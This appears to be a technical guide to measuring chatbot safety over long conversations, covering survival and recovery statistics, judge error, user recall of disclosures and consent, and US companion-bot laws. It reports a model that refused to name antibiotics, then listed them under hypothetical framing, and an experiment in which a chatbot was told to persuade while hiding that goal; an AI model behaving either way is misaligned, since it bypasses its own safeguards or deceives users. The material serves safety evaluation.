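Recovery is the share of failures followed by a safe reply, either on the next turn or within a fixed number of turns. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, 495 (20%) of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at turn 2 were safe again at turn 3.

Survival only measures the time to the first failure, so models with the same survival can give very different numbers of unsafe replies. Suppose two models each have a 0.5% chance of failing on any turn after a safe reply, which gives both a survival of 37% at turn 200. Over a 200-turn conversation, a model with a 50% chance of recovering on each turn after a failure will give about 2 unsafe replies on average, while one with a 5% chance will give about 17. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* recommends measuring both recovery and the time to the first unsafe reply.

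A safe reply doesn't undo an earlier unsafe one. In one of Jamil and Schmitt's conversations, a user had a tooth infection that was spreading toward the neck. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to name an antibiotic, then listed several when the user asked hypothetically. On the third turn, it declined to go over them again and urged the user to go to an emergency room. That last reply counts as safe, even though the user already had the names of the antibiotics.

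### When users leave early

Simulated conversations can all run to turn 200, but real users leave when they like. If a conversation ends at turn 60 without a failure, we don't know whether it would have failed later. Statisticians call this censoring. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each conversation in the hazard calculation only for as long as it lasts.

Suppose 1,000 conversations begin, 20 fail within 50 turns, and 500 of the others end at turn 50. Of the 480 that continue, 24 fail by turn 100. Survival at turn 100 is (1 − 20/1,000) × (1 − 24/480), or 93.1%. Counting the 500 short conversations as successes would give 95.6%, and leaving them out altogether would give 91.2%.

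The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that people who left faced the same risk as those who stayed. With a chatbot, leaving may depend on safety. Someone may quit because the replies have become strange, just before a clear failure, which makes the product look safer than it is. Or a good crisis referral may end the chat because the user goes to call the helpline, while a model that handles the crisis badly keeps the person talking. People in distress may also stay longest, so the late turns reflect their conversations rather than the typical user's.

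The size of the possible error depends on how many of the 500 people who left would have failed. If they would have failed at twice the rate of those who stayed, true survival would be 90.6%. If all of them would have failed, it would be 45.6%. Reports based on real logs should therefore state how many conversations were still running at each point, and testers should read the last few turns of a sample of conversations that ended early.

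Simulated conversations avoid the problem only if the simulated user can't leave. Some simulators stop when the user says thanks or goodbye, which brings the problem back.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose 300 independent conversations reach turn 200 without a failure. If a share p of all such conversations would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the result supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1% per conversation. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of conversations. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 conversations without a failure and cost $192,000 in input tokens, at the uncached price of $64 per conversation.

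The limit applies only to the length tested. Three hundred clean conversations of 20 turns support a failure rate below 1% over 20 turns. If the hazard stayed the same, almost 10% of conversations could still fail by turn 200, and more could if the hazard rose.

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies survival analysis to prompts whose chance of an unsafe reply may be as low as one in a million. It counts repeated attempts at a single prompt, so it could help estimate the risk of one probe but doesn't measure fading over a conversation.

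Replies from the same conversation also tend to resemble each other, so 20,000 replies from 100 conversations carry less information than 20,000 separate ones. If every conversation has m turns and ρ is the correlation between any two of its replies, the equivalent number of independent replies is:

total replies / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 conversations of 200 turns each and a correlation of 0.05 between replies in the same conversation, the equivalent number of independent replies is 20,000 / 10.95, or about 1,800. For an overall safe-response rate of 95%, the margin of error is about ±1 point, whereas treating all 20,000 replies as independent would give ±0.3. Longer conversations barely improve precision, because the equivalent number can never exceed 2,000 with 100 conversations and this correlation. The margin for the rate at turn 200 alone is about ±4 points, because each conversation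 supplies only one reply at that turn.

Testers can get the margins of error right without knowing the correlation by using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the result. This works as long as they draw whole conversations, not single replies. Jamil and Schmitt drew whole scenarios 5,000 times, keeping all eight models' conversations about a scenario together, which also makes comparisons between the models fairer.

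In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested several automatic methods for detecting declines within a single 100-turn conversation and found that they could reliably detect only very large ones.

### Errors made by the judge

Even a good judge's errors add up over 200 turns. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 87% of safe conversations (1 − 0.99^200). To keep that figure below 5%, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 3,900 safe replies.

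The model with a true hazard of 0.5% would also have a measured survival of about 5% at turn 200 instead of 37%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, such as those with a character who jokes about death. Clustering would lower the share of conversations with a flag, but the flags would then fall mostly on one kind of user.

Judges often have false-alarm rates well above 1%. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) used a judge to find simulated speakers who slipped into their partner's role. After the researchers changed how the models received the conversation history, the judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, but human readers found no real cases. Rates also vary by type of case. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges in Chinese and found that the median judge wrongly flagged 42% of safe replies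 to one kind of disguised request.

Having people check every flag removes most false alarms. With 300 conversations of 200 turns, a 1% rate produces about 600 false flags, which a small team can read. If that is too many, testers can correct the overall rate:

true unsafe rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge's catch rate is the share of unsafe replies it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe replies it flags. If the catch rate is 90%, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the judge flags 3% of all replies, the true share of unsafe replies is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%.

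The correction works only if testers know the judge's error rates at the turn being measured. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate stays at 2%, but the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 1% at turn 1 to 4% at turn 200 because it is less accurate on long transcripts. The measured safe-response rate would fall from 97% to 94%, and the tester would wrongly report fading.

Judges don't always get worse as transcripts get longer. In *ObjexMT* (2025), judges had to identify the user's real goal in manipulative conversations. Their accuracy was 33% on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and 81% on the longest, though even most of the long ones were far shorter than 200 turns. Jamil and Schmitt's judge agreed with two physicians on 96% of replies at turn 1 and 93% at turns 2 and 3. It did worse on sequences of replies, finding only 33 of the 46 recoveries the physicians found, along with 7 that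 they rejected.

Testers therefore need to audit the judge separately at early and late turns. Reading replies that the judge passed is a slow way to find its misses, because even if 300 of them were all passed correctly, the judge could still be wrong about up to 1% of the replies it passes. That error rate could be many times the hazard the test is meant to measure.

Planting known failures is more efficient. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) took 100 safe spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and made 24,000 variants, each with one turn replaced by an unsafe version. The variants covered every position, eight kinds of harm and five levels of severity. Comparing a judge's scores for the same harm at different positions shows whether the judge overlooks problems in some parts of a conversation. For a 200-turn test, a team could plant 100 unsafe replies at turn 1 and the same 100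 at turn 200, provided they still make sense there. It should also include safe replies to measure false alarms.

Human labels also need to be checked. The people in Ivry and Watanabe's study recognized 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also flagged about 15% of the safe ones. They may have been too ready to find harm because most of the dialogues they heard were unsafe. An audit sample should include many ordinary replies, and at least two people should independently label every reply in the sample.

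### Weaknesses of some published measures

**SafeMT's Safety Index.** Zhu and colleagues combine their results into a single score from 0 to 1:

index = (1 − weighted attack success) × (1 − average inconsistency)

Attack success is the share of unsafe replies, measured at dialogue lengths of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns. The overall score weights each length of k turns in proportion to e^(−k), because the researchers consider early failures more serious. Single messages therefore get 70% of the weight, two-turn dialogues 26% and eight-turn dialogues less than 0.1%. A result at turn 200 would have almost no effect on the score.

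Inconsistency is the standard deviation of the results for each request, starting from the shortest dialogue in which the attack worked. This penalizes recovery. A model that was always safe at lengths 1 and 2 and always unsafe at 4, 6 and 8 would score 0.96, because its results don't vary after the first failure. If it failed only at length 4 and was safe again at 6 and 8, it would score about 0.51. The index is therefore a poor measure of fading, although the attack success rates behind it are useful.

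*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports the same index and adds the share of conversations with any failure, the share that fail on the last turn, and survival curves over ten turns. The curves depend on the cutoff for failure, which is a score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers repeated the analysis with other cutoffs, which is good practice.

**SPASM's embedding distance.** Luo and Laban measured how far simulated users drifted from their assigned personas. They asked the same questions about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and at intervals during it. A program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the first answer:

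drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a drift of 0 means no measurable change. The method takes little compute and needs no judge, so it is convenient for checking whether a simulated user still matches its description. But a distance of 0.1 has no fixed meaning for safety. "Take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" may be very close, while two good crisis referrals worded differently may be further apart.

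Similarity between answers can mislead, because a model can settle on a wrong answer and repeat it in much the same words. In Şenol's experiment, models had to track quantities such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns, with question difficulty held steady. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, while repeated answers at the same turn became more similar. The experiment did not compare answers from different turns.

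*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used survival analysis to study how long nine models kept a correct answer under pressure to change it. Each conversation began with a question the model had answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages such as appeals to experts or to the user's feelings. The first wrong answer counted as a failure.

The researchers compared two main ways of modeling the risk. A Cox model multiplies the hazard by a factor that stays the same at every turn, and an accelerated failure time model stretches or shortens the time to failure. The accelerated failure time models predicted better, with error scores of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox approach. The size of that advantage is doubtful, because one of the accelerated failure time models has a reported error of exactly 0.000 at the last turn, which would mean perfect prediction.

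An abrupt change from one user message to the next raised the hazard, by an estimated factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The total change over the whole conversation seemed to protect the model, which the researchers suggest is because models adapt. But they also found that the quarter of conversations with the most total change had a median survival of only 4.2 turns, compared with nearly 8 in the low-risk group. The apparent protection may be a selection effect. Total change grows as a conversation continues, so conversations that survive longer will tend to have more of it even if it doesn't help.

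The team also built a monitor that warns when a failure is likely within two turns. It warned before 76% of failures, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that stayed correct for all eight turns. If false alarms continued at that rate, more than 99% of safe 200-turn conversations would have at least one.

The method suits safety tests well, but the results apply to factual answers over eight turns. Because the study kept only conversations with a correct first answer, its survival curves leave out differences between models on the first turn. A safety report should also show turn-1 failures.

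### A specimen result

Models that are about equally safe on the first turn can differ a lot later. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave unsafe first replies in 20.0% of conversations and GPT-5.4 in 20.4%. Of the conversations that began safely, 48.5% later failed with Opus and 67.4% with GPT-5.4.

The example below reports a 200-turn test of two fictional models for a companion app. Each model had 300 simulated conversations based on the same 300 everyday and emotional scenarios. The test used the app's real system prompt and a fixed version of each model. The probe was a first mention of suicidal thoughts. In the main conversations, a failure was any breach of the app's inventory of safety signals, and people checked every reply that the judge flagged. The judge caught 97 of 100 unsafe replies planted at turn 1 and 96 of 100 planted at turn 200. Ranges in parentheses are 95%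 intervals.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe replies to the probe** | | |
| Turn 1 | 98% (96–99) | 98% (96–99) |
| Turn 10 | 98% | 97% |
| Turn 50 | 97% | 94% |
| Turn 100 | 97% | 87% |
| Turn 200 | 96% (93–98) | 76% (71–80) |
| Retention, turn 200 / turn 1 | 98% | 78% |
| **Main conversations** | | |
| Hazard per turn, turns 1–50 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hazard per turn, turns 51–100 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
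| Hazard per turn, turns 101–200 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| No failure by turn 50 | 95% | 95% |
| No failure by turn 200 | 82% (77–86) | 28% (24–34) |
| Median turn of first failure | Not reached | 145 |
| Average failure-free turns, out of 200 | 181 | 141 |
| Safe on the turn after the first failure | 43 of 54 (80%) | 86 of 214 (40%) |

(One of Model B's 215 first failures came at turn 200, so no reply followed it.)

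Both models would probably have passed a 50-turn test. Survival was the same at that point, and the 3-point gap on the probe could easily have been due to chance. By turn 200, the gap on the probe was 20 points and the intervals were far apart.

Model A hardly fades, but 18% of its conversations still contain a failure because a small risk on each turn adds up over 200 turns. Reminders late in the conversation would do little to help, so its developers need to lower the risk from the start. Model B's hazard is ten times higher after turn 100 than before turn 50, and the model usually doesn't recover on the turn after a failure. The team should test whether repeating the safety instructions from about turn 50 keeps Model B's hazard down.

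## Testing what users still understand and agree to

A model can keep all its safeguards through turn 200 while the user forgets what the app told them at turn 1. Testers can rarely detect this from transcripts, because users seldom say what they believe about the software. Testers have to ask users or watch for choices that depend on those beliefs.

### Four things to measure

The imagined companion app tells new users that the company stores their chats. Late in the conversation, a tester can measure four things about that notice.

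| Measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Recall of the notice | "Which of these notices did you see when you signed up?" |
| Knowledge of the fact | "Does the company keep what you write here?" |
| Understanding of what it implies | "If you deleted the app tonight, what would happen to the things you wrote last week?" |
| Behavior that reflects it | Whether the user leaves out names, or turns storage off, before writing about something private |

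A user can pass one of these tests and fail another. One user may have forgotten the notice but know from the news that chatbot companies keep chats. Another may know this but assume that deleting the app erases everything. A third may understand all of this and still share a diagnosis because they don't mind the company keeping it. Behavior is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group that never saw the notice.

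A user who is asked whether the company keeps chats learns that it might. Testers should therefore observe behavior first, then ask what would happen to the messages, then ask whether the company keeps them, and ask about the notice last.

### An experiment on disclosing persuasive intent

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured something close to all four. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen at random. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

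One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card labeled "AI generated" before the chat, then a banner above and below the messages throughout the conversation. The third group's card had the same label but added that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion. It also stated the position the chatbot would take and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide the goal. This group's banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Participants had to stay on either card for at least ten seconds. The chatbot had no information about which notice, if any, each participant had seen.

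| Result | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported seeing an AI label | 29.5% | 97.8% | Not reported |
| Reported seeing an intent disclosure | Not reported | 1.4% | 79.1% |
| Knew they had talked to a chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Average shift toward the policy (0 to 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

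The AI label made no practical difference to persuasion, and the analysis rules out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Adding the intent disclosure cut the shift roughly in half. It was 6.8 points smaller than with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

This is probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot and so learned nothing new from the label, while the intent disclosure revealed something the chatbot was trying to hide.

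This suggests that users may stay aware that they are talking to an AI throughout a long conversation but forget the details they were told about it. Each fast, polished reply is more evidence that software is writing, so users don't need to remember the label. But the replies don't show what the company does with the chat or whose interests the chatbot serves, so users have to remember those things. About a fifth of the third group couldn't recall the intent disclosure a few minutes after seeing it. Some of them probably never took it in, since they had very little time to forget it and there was a banner on the screen.

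Yes-or-no questions can overstate how many users remember a label, as shown by the 29.5% who said they remembered one that didn't exist. Suppose people who don't remember a label still say yes 29.5% of the time. If half of all users remembered the label at turn 200, about 65% would say they did, and if nobody remembered it, nearly 30% still would. The correction for a judge's false alarms works here too. The false-alarm rate is the yes rate in a group that never saw the label, and the catch rate is 100%, which assumes that everyone who remembers the label says yes.

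This correction lowers the figure for the AI label from 97.8% to 96.9%. The difference would grow as people forgot the label. Only 1.4% of the label group falsely reported an intent disclosure, so questions about unusual content test memory better than questions about a label that people expect to see.

### What six turns can't show

The banner stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether a disclosure still protects people after it disappears. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the disclosure's effect may weaken as users get used to it. They also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been persuasive. The card combined the chatbot's goal, method and secrecy, so the result doesn't show which of these people reacted to.

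They also estimated the effect among people who recalled the disclosure at 8.6 points, compared with 6.7 for the whole group in the same analysis. The 8.6-point estimate assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who couldn't recall it afterward. That may be wrong, because someone can read a warning, argue back throughout the chat because of it, and then forget it. Poor recall at turn 200 therefore doesn't prove that a disclosure has stopped working.

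A longer version could test whether the intent card still protects people, separately from whether they remember it. Everyone would have an ordinary conversation with the chatbot, and half would see the card at turn 1, with no banner afterward. The chatbot would start arguing for a policy at turn 2 for some people and at turn 150 for others. If the card halved the shift in people's views at turn 2 but made no difference at turn 150, its protection would have faded, even if people said they remembered it.

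### Beliefs and sharing over days and weeks

Longer studies have followed users for up to a month. They measure length in days or sessions instead of turns, and they track closeness, trust and sharing more than whether users remember a notice.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and a third started fresh each day. With all three, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, thought it was more competent, and became more inclined to follow its advice. These changes were small, at about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per session.

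People also revealed more about themselves as the sessions went on. The number of disclosures in their messages rose by about 0.16 per session with the chatbot that started afresh each time and 0.25 with the one that remembered. But people who used the version with memory didn't rate their conversations as more intimate than people who used the other. If that result holds up, asking users how much they have shared will miss some of the increase. The result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the difference in average counts over the whole study (3.3 against 3.0) narrowly missed significance.

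By the end, participants were also more accepting of people sharing intimate information with AI. This attitude changed more than their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from a chatbot. So a user's idea of what is normal to share can change within a week of agreeing to the terms.

Every group in that study talked to a chatbot and answered the same questions each day, so answering the questions could have caused some of the change. The topics also changed daily, and if everyone got them in the same order, the later ones may have prompted more disclosure.

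*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a comparison group without a chatbot. For three weeks, 183 people were randomly assigned either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. The study measured anthropomorphism on days 7, 14 and 21 by asking participants to rate how far the chatbot or game had human qualities such as consciousness.

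The more people wanted company on day 1, the more human they found Replika at all three time points, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.45. Loneliness on day 1 didn't predict how human they found it. People who saw Replika as more human also said it affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. But compared with the word games, Replika had no significant overall effect on social health.

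The ratings began a week into the trial, so they can't show how much beliefs had changed since it started. The word-game players also attributed some mental states to their games, so a humanlike rating doesn't prove that someone has forgotten they are using software. The result about wanting company may be the most useful for testers. An average across all users could look steady while the people who came for companionship changed their view a good deal, so it makes sense to ask users at sign-up whether they want company and report the groups separately.

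Changes can also reverse. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of companion apps chatted once a week for four weeks with a plain, general-purpose bot. In the first week, they rated it much like their own companion on many of the 22 measures. The gap between the ratings widened significantly on 16 measures in the second week, then narrowed from the third. A tester who compared only weeks 1 and 2 would have concluded that users were becoming more detached, while one who compared only weeks 2 and 4 would have concluded the opposite. Only 84 people finished, so the gap may have narrowed partly because less enthusiastic users left.

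Interviews show that people can share more over time without any change in what they know. Chiu and Foote (2026) talked to 15 users of companion apps, most of them on Replika. Many had begun with basic facts, then shared more personal ones as the character came to seem more human. Several had shared more than they intended, and one said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake".

These users remembered that a company was involved. Many withheld their full names or photos, and some doubted that deleting a chat would erase it. Yet several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it having too much data. If these accounts are typical, a test of whether users know that the company stores chats would show little loss of awareness, even as their sharing changed considerably.

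### When sharing outgrows consent

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, provide evidence of how much people's sharing can change after they agree to data storage. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026. Early in that period, 60% to 70% of users revealed personal data. After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, that share rose to more than 90%.

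The kinds of data also became more varied, and their diversity score rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. If this is the Shannon index, which the researchers used for conversation topics, the change is like going from about three equally common kinds of data to six. Users revealed personal data in more than 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant.

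These trends cover three years, during which the models changed and people found new uses for them. The average conversation had only six turns. The logs therefore show that what users share can grow beyond what they agreed to at sign-up, but not how quickly this happens within one long chat.

Testers can measure that directly by listing the kinds of data that the consent screen names and comparing them with the kinds the user has shared by turn t:

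share outside consent at turn t = kinds shared by turn t but not named at the start / all kinds shared by turn t

Suppose the companion app's consent screen names the user's name, hobbies and daily activities. One user's conversation might go like this:

| By turn | New kinds of data shared | Outside consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily activities | 0 of 1 |
| 10 | Name, hobbies | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 50 | Job, a sister's divorce | 2 of 5 (40%) |
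| 100 | Physical health | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 200 | A psychiatric diagnosis, debts | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Karnam and colleagues' coding scheme is a good starting point for the list. Like the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, it separates ordinary personal data, such as names and contact details, from special categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Testers should report the special categories separately, because revealing one diagnosis can matter more than revealing many hobbies. Information about other people, such as the user's sister, also needs its own line, because the user can't consent for them.

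The researchers used GPT-4o to label the messages, and its labels for personal data were 79% accurate in a sample that people checked. In a running total of the kinds of data shared, one wrong label can add a kind that stays in the total for the rest of the conversation. A person should therefore check the first message labeled with each new kind, which would mean eight checks in this example.

The measure has a loophole because nothing can fall outside a consent screen that covers "anything you write". Testers can avoid this by asking a separate group of new users which kinds of data they expect to share, and using that list in place of the company's. A large gap between the two lists would suggest that the consent was too broad to mean much to the people who gave it.

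Users also may not mind sharing data outside the original list. *The research relationship* describes focus groups with participants in UK Biobank, a large store of health data and samples for research. The details of their original consent mattered little to them, and they didn't want the biobank to ask again before using their medical records. But they had joined to help others, and may have trusted a research body more than they would an app company. At turn 200, testers should show users the kinds of data they have shared and ask whether they agree to the company storing each kind.

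### What patients remember of their consent

Medical researchers have studied memory of consent for decades, and some of their results also show that people remember the basic fact better than the specifics. In *Informed consent for research obtained during the intensive care unit stay*, 80% of 44 patients knew they had been in a trial when asked about ten days later, but only 32% could also give its purpose and risk. In *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, 87% of biobank donors recalled discussing the donation of biological material, but only 48% recalled that other hospitals or universities might use their samples, and 20% recalled that drug companies might. Many donors did not remember who might use their samples, and chatbot users most need to remember the same thing about their data.

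People can forget even the most basic part of what they agreed to. *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent* reports that 32% of 231 people didn't know after 30 days that they, or the relative they had consented for, were in a trial. The patients' median age was 83, so younger people would probably do better. But researchers spent an average of 24 minutes explaining the study, far longer than most people spend on a sign-up screen.

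Knowledge of the right to withdraw varies widely. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies and found that about 76% of participants understood it. In a Swedish biobank described in *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, only 31.6% did. This may be because people in a trial keep meeting the researchers, while biobank donors give a sample once and may hear nothing more. Storing chats is more like the biobank, because users agree once and then don't see the data build up.

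People who score low after months may have misunderstood from the start rather than forgotten. *Taking part in a pharmacogenetic clinical trial* found no difference on the main questions between people interviewed soon after the trial and those interviewed much later. This possibility is another reason to measure understanding at turn 1, since developers would need to fix a confusing consent screen before adding reminders.

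*Broad consent in the emergency department* offers a method that chatbot testers could copy. The consent form had separate modules, such as one for clinical data and another for biological samples, and the researchers compared what each of 225 patients had signed with what they recalled signing. The two differed for 9.8% to 16.4% of patients, depending on the module, mostly because people forgot a permission they had given. A chatbot app could make the same comparison for permissions covering storage, model training and sharing with other companies. It should count forgotten permissions separately from forgotten refusals, because a user who wrongly believes they refused training may write things they would otherwise keep private.

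Later changes to an agreement are hard to remember too. *Perceptions, experiences, and motivation of COVID-19 vaccine trial participants in South Africa* reports interviews with 25 participants whom researchers had asked to consent again three times as the trial changed. Most remembered signing another form, but only one could recall all three changes. A record that a user accepted new terms at turn 120 is therefore weak evidence that they know at turn 200 what changed.

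### Why each person should answer only once

Asking users about a notice also reminds them of it. A user who is asked at turn 10 whether the company stores chats will probably think about storage more than they otherwise would, and may remember the answer at turn 200.

*How informed is consent in vulnerable populations?* may show this effect. Researchers interviewed women in a Tanzanian medical trial after 4, 24 and 52 weeks and found no significant trend in their understanding. But the trial treated consent as a continuous process, so the women encountered the information repeatedly. Although that is good for participants, the result can't show how much people would remember without reminders.

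Asking users a question during a conversation can affect their later answers. When testing a model, researchers can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy, but they can't return a person to the state they were in before the question. They can instead randomly assign each person to answer only once, at turn 1, 10, 50, 100 or 200.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the fall that the team wants to detect. If recall is p₁ in one group and p₂ in another, a standard formula for each group is:

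n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 80% to 65% would take 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 136 people per group, so five groups would need 680 people. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 75%, would take about 1,090 people per group.

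False memories increase the number of people the test needs. If 30% of the people who had forgotten the notice still said they remembered it, a real fall from 80% to 65% would appear as a fall from 86% to 75.5%, and the test would need about 218 people per group. Asking about specific content in the notice would require far fewer people, because fewer would guess correctly.

Some participants will also drop out. Hwang and colleagues lost 24% of theirs in four weeks, and at that rate about 180 people would have to start for 136 to finish. Those who reach turn 200 may be the ones who like the app most or pay the closest attention. To keep the groups comparable, everyone should continue to turn 200 no matter when they answer the questions, and the analysis should include only those who get there.

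Testers can also check for the reminder effect by questioning the turn-10 group again at turn 200 and comparing its score with that of the group answering for the first time. If 75% of the turn-10 group and 65% of the other group recall the notice, the earlier question probably helped. Testers would need about 326 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably, so with 136 it would be only weak evidence.

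At the pace of the human testers described earlier, 200 turns take more than two hours. The personalization and Replika studies paid $20 an hour, and at that rate 680 people would cost about $31,000. A team with less money could start by testing only at turns 1 and 200, which would take 272 people and cost about $12,000. It could still measure sharing for everyone at every turn, because that only requires coding the transcripts.

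## Renewing disclosures and consent during a conversation

When tests show that users have lost track of something the app told them at turn 1, the operator can repeat it. The operator has to decide when the notice appears, what form it takes and what it contains. For companion apps, the law now determines some of these choices, but an operator can comply with most of the rules while showing very few notices in a 200-turn chat.

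### The legal minimum

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They differ on how often operators must repeat the AI notice.

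New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), covers users of every age. An operator must show a notice at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025).

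California's current law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), is narrower. It requires the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and the operator doesn't have to repeat it.

California is replacing that rule for minors with Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support, as reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three-hour reminder and, from July 1, 2027, requires a notice that operators reinforce "periodically during extended interactions". According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most new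 duties follow in July. The bill sets no later date for the deletion, so California may have neither rule for six months. An operator that already shows the reminder has little reason to remove it during that gap.

| Place and users | First notice | Repeats | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, everyone | Start of an interaction, but not more than once a day | Every 3 hours | Since November 5, 2025 |
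| California, known minors | Required, with no set time | Every 3 hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Since January 1, 2026, but repealed by the new law |
| California, children | Required, with no set time | "Periodically" | From July 1, 2027 |
| Washington, everyone | Start of an interaction | Every 3 hours, or every hour for minors | From January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut, if a user could think the companion is human | First interaction in any 24 hours | Every 3 hours, or every hour for minors | 2027 |
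| European Union, everyone | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | None | August 2, 2026, in the Act as adopted |

The Washington row comes from the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), whose hourly rule also covers any companion aimed at minors. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) reports that Connecticut operators can skip the timed notices if they keep a written notice on the screen throughout.

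Summaries of these laws sometimes disagree, so an operator should work from the statute itself. Morrison Foerster and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* both list Georgia among the states with an hourly rule for minors, while MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists it among those with a three-hour rule for everyone.

The European duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It applies to AI systems that interact directly with people, not just companion chatbots. A single notice satisfies it, however long the conversation runs. The European Commission has since proposed changes to parts of the Act's timetable, so the date in the table also needs checking against the current text.

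### Three hours can be a very long chat

At one turn a minute, three hours is 180 turns, so under New York's rule a 179-turn chat needs only the opening notice, and a 200-turn chat needs just one reminder after it. The number of notices a user sees by turn 200 therefore depends on how fast they write.

| Pace | Time to reach turn 200 | Three-hour reminders | Hourly reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns a minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | None | 1, at turn 120 |
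| One turn a minute | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1, at turn 180 | 3, at turns 60, 120 and 180 |
| One turn every two minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2, at turns 90 and 180 | 6, every 30 turns |

Someone who instead spreads the 200 turns over 20 days, ten at a time, will see 20 opening notices in New York. So the rule gives the fewest notices to people who finish a long conversation quickly in one evening, and they may well be the people lawmakers had most in mind.

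It is also unclear when an interaction starts and ends. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines neither "interaction" nor "session", and Washington's law doesn't define them either. Suppose a New Yorker chats for 2 hours and 50 minutes, takes a ten-minute break, and chats for another 2 hours and 50 minutes. If the interaction continues through the break, a reminder is due as soon as they return. If the break ends the interaction, the three-hour clock restarts, and no new opening notice is due because they have already had one that day. On that reading, the operator could show one notice in 340 turns.

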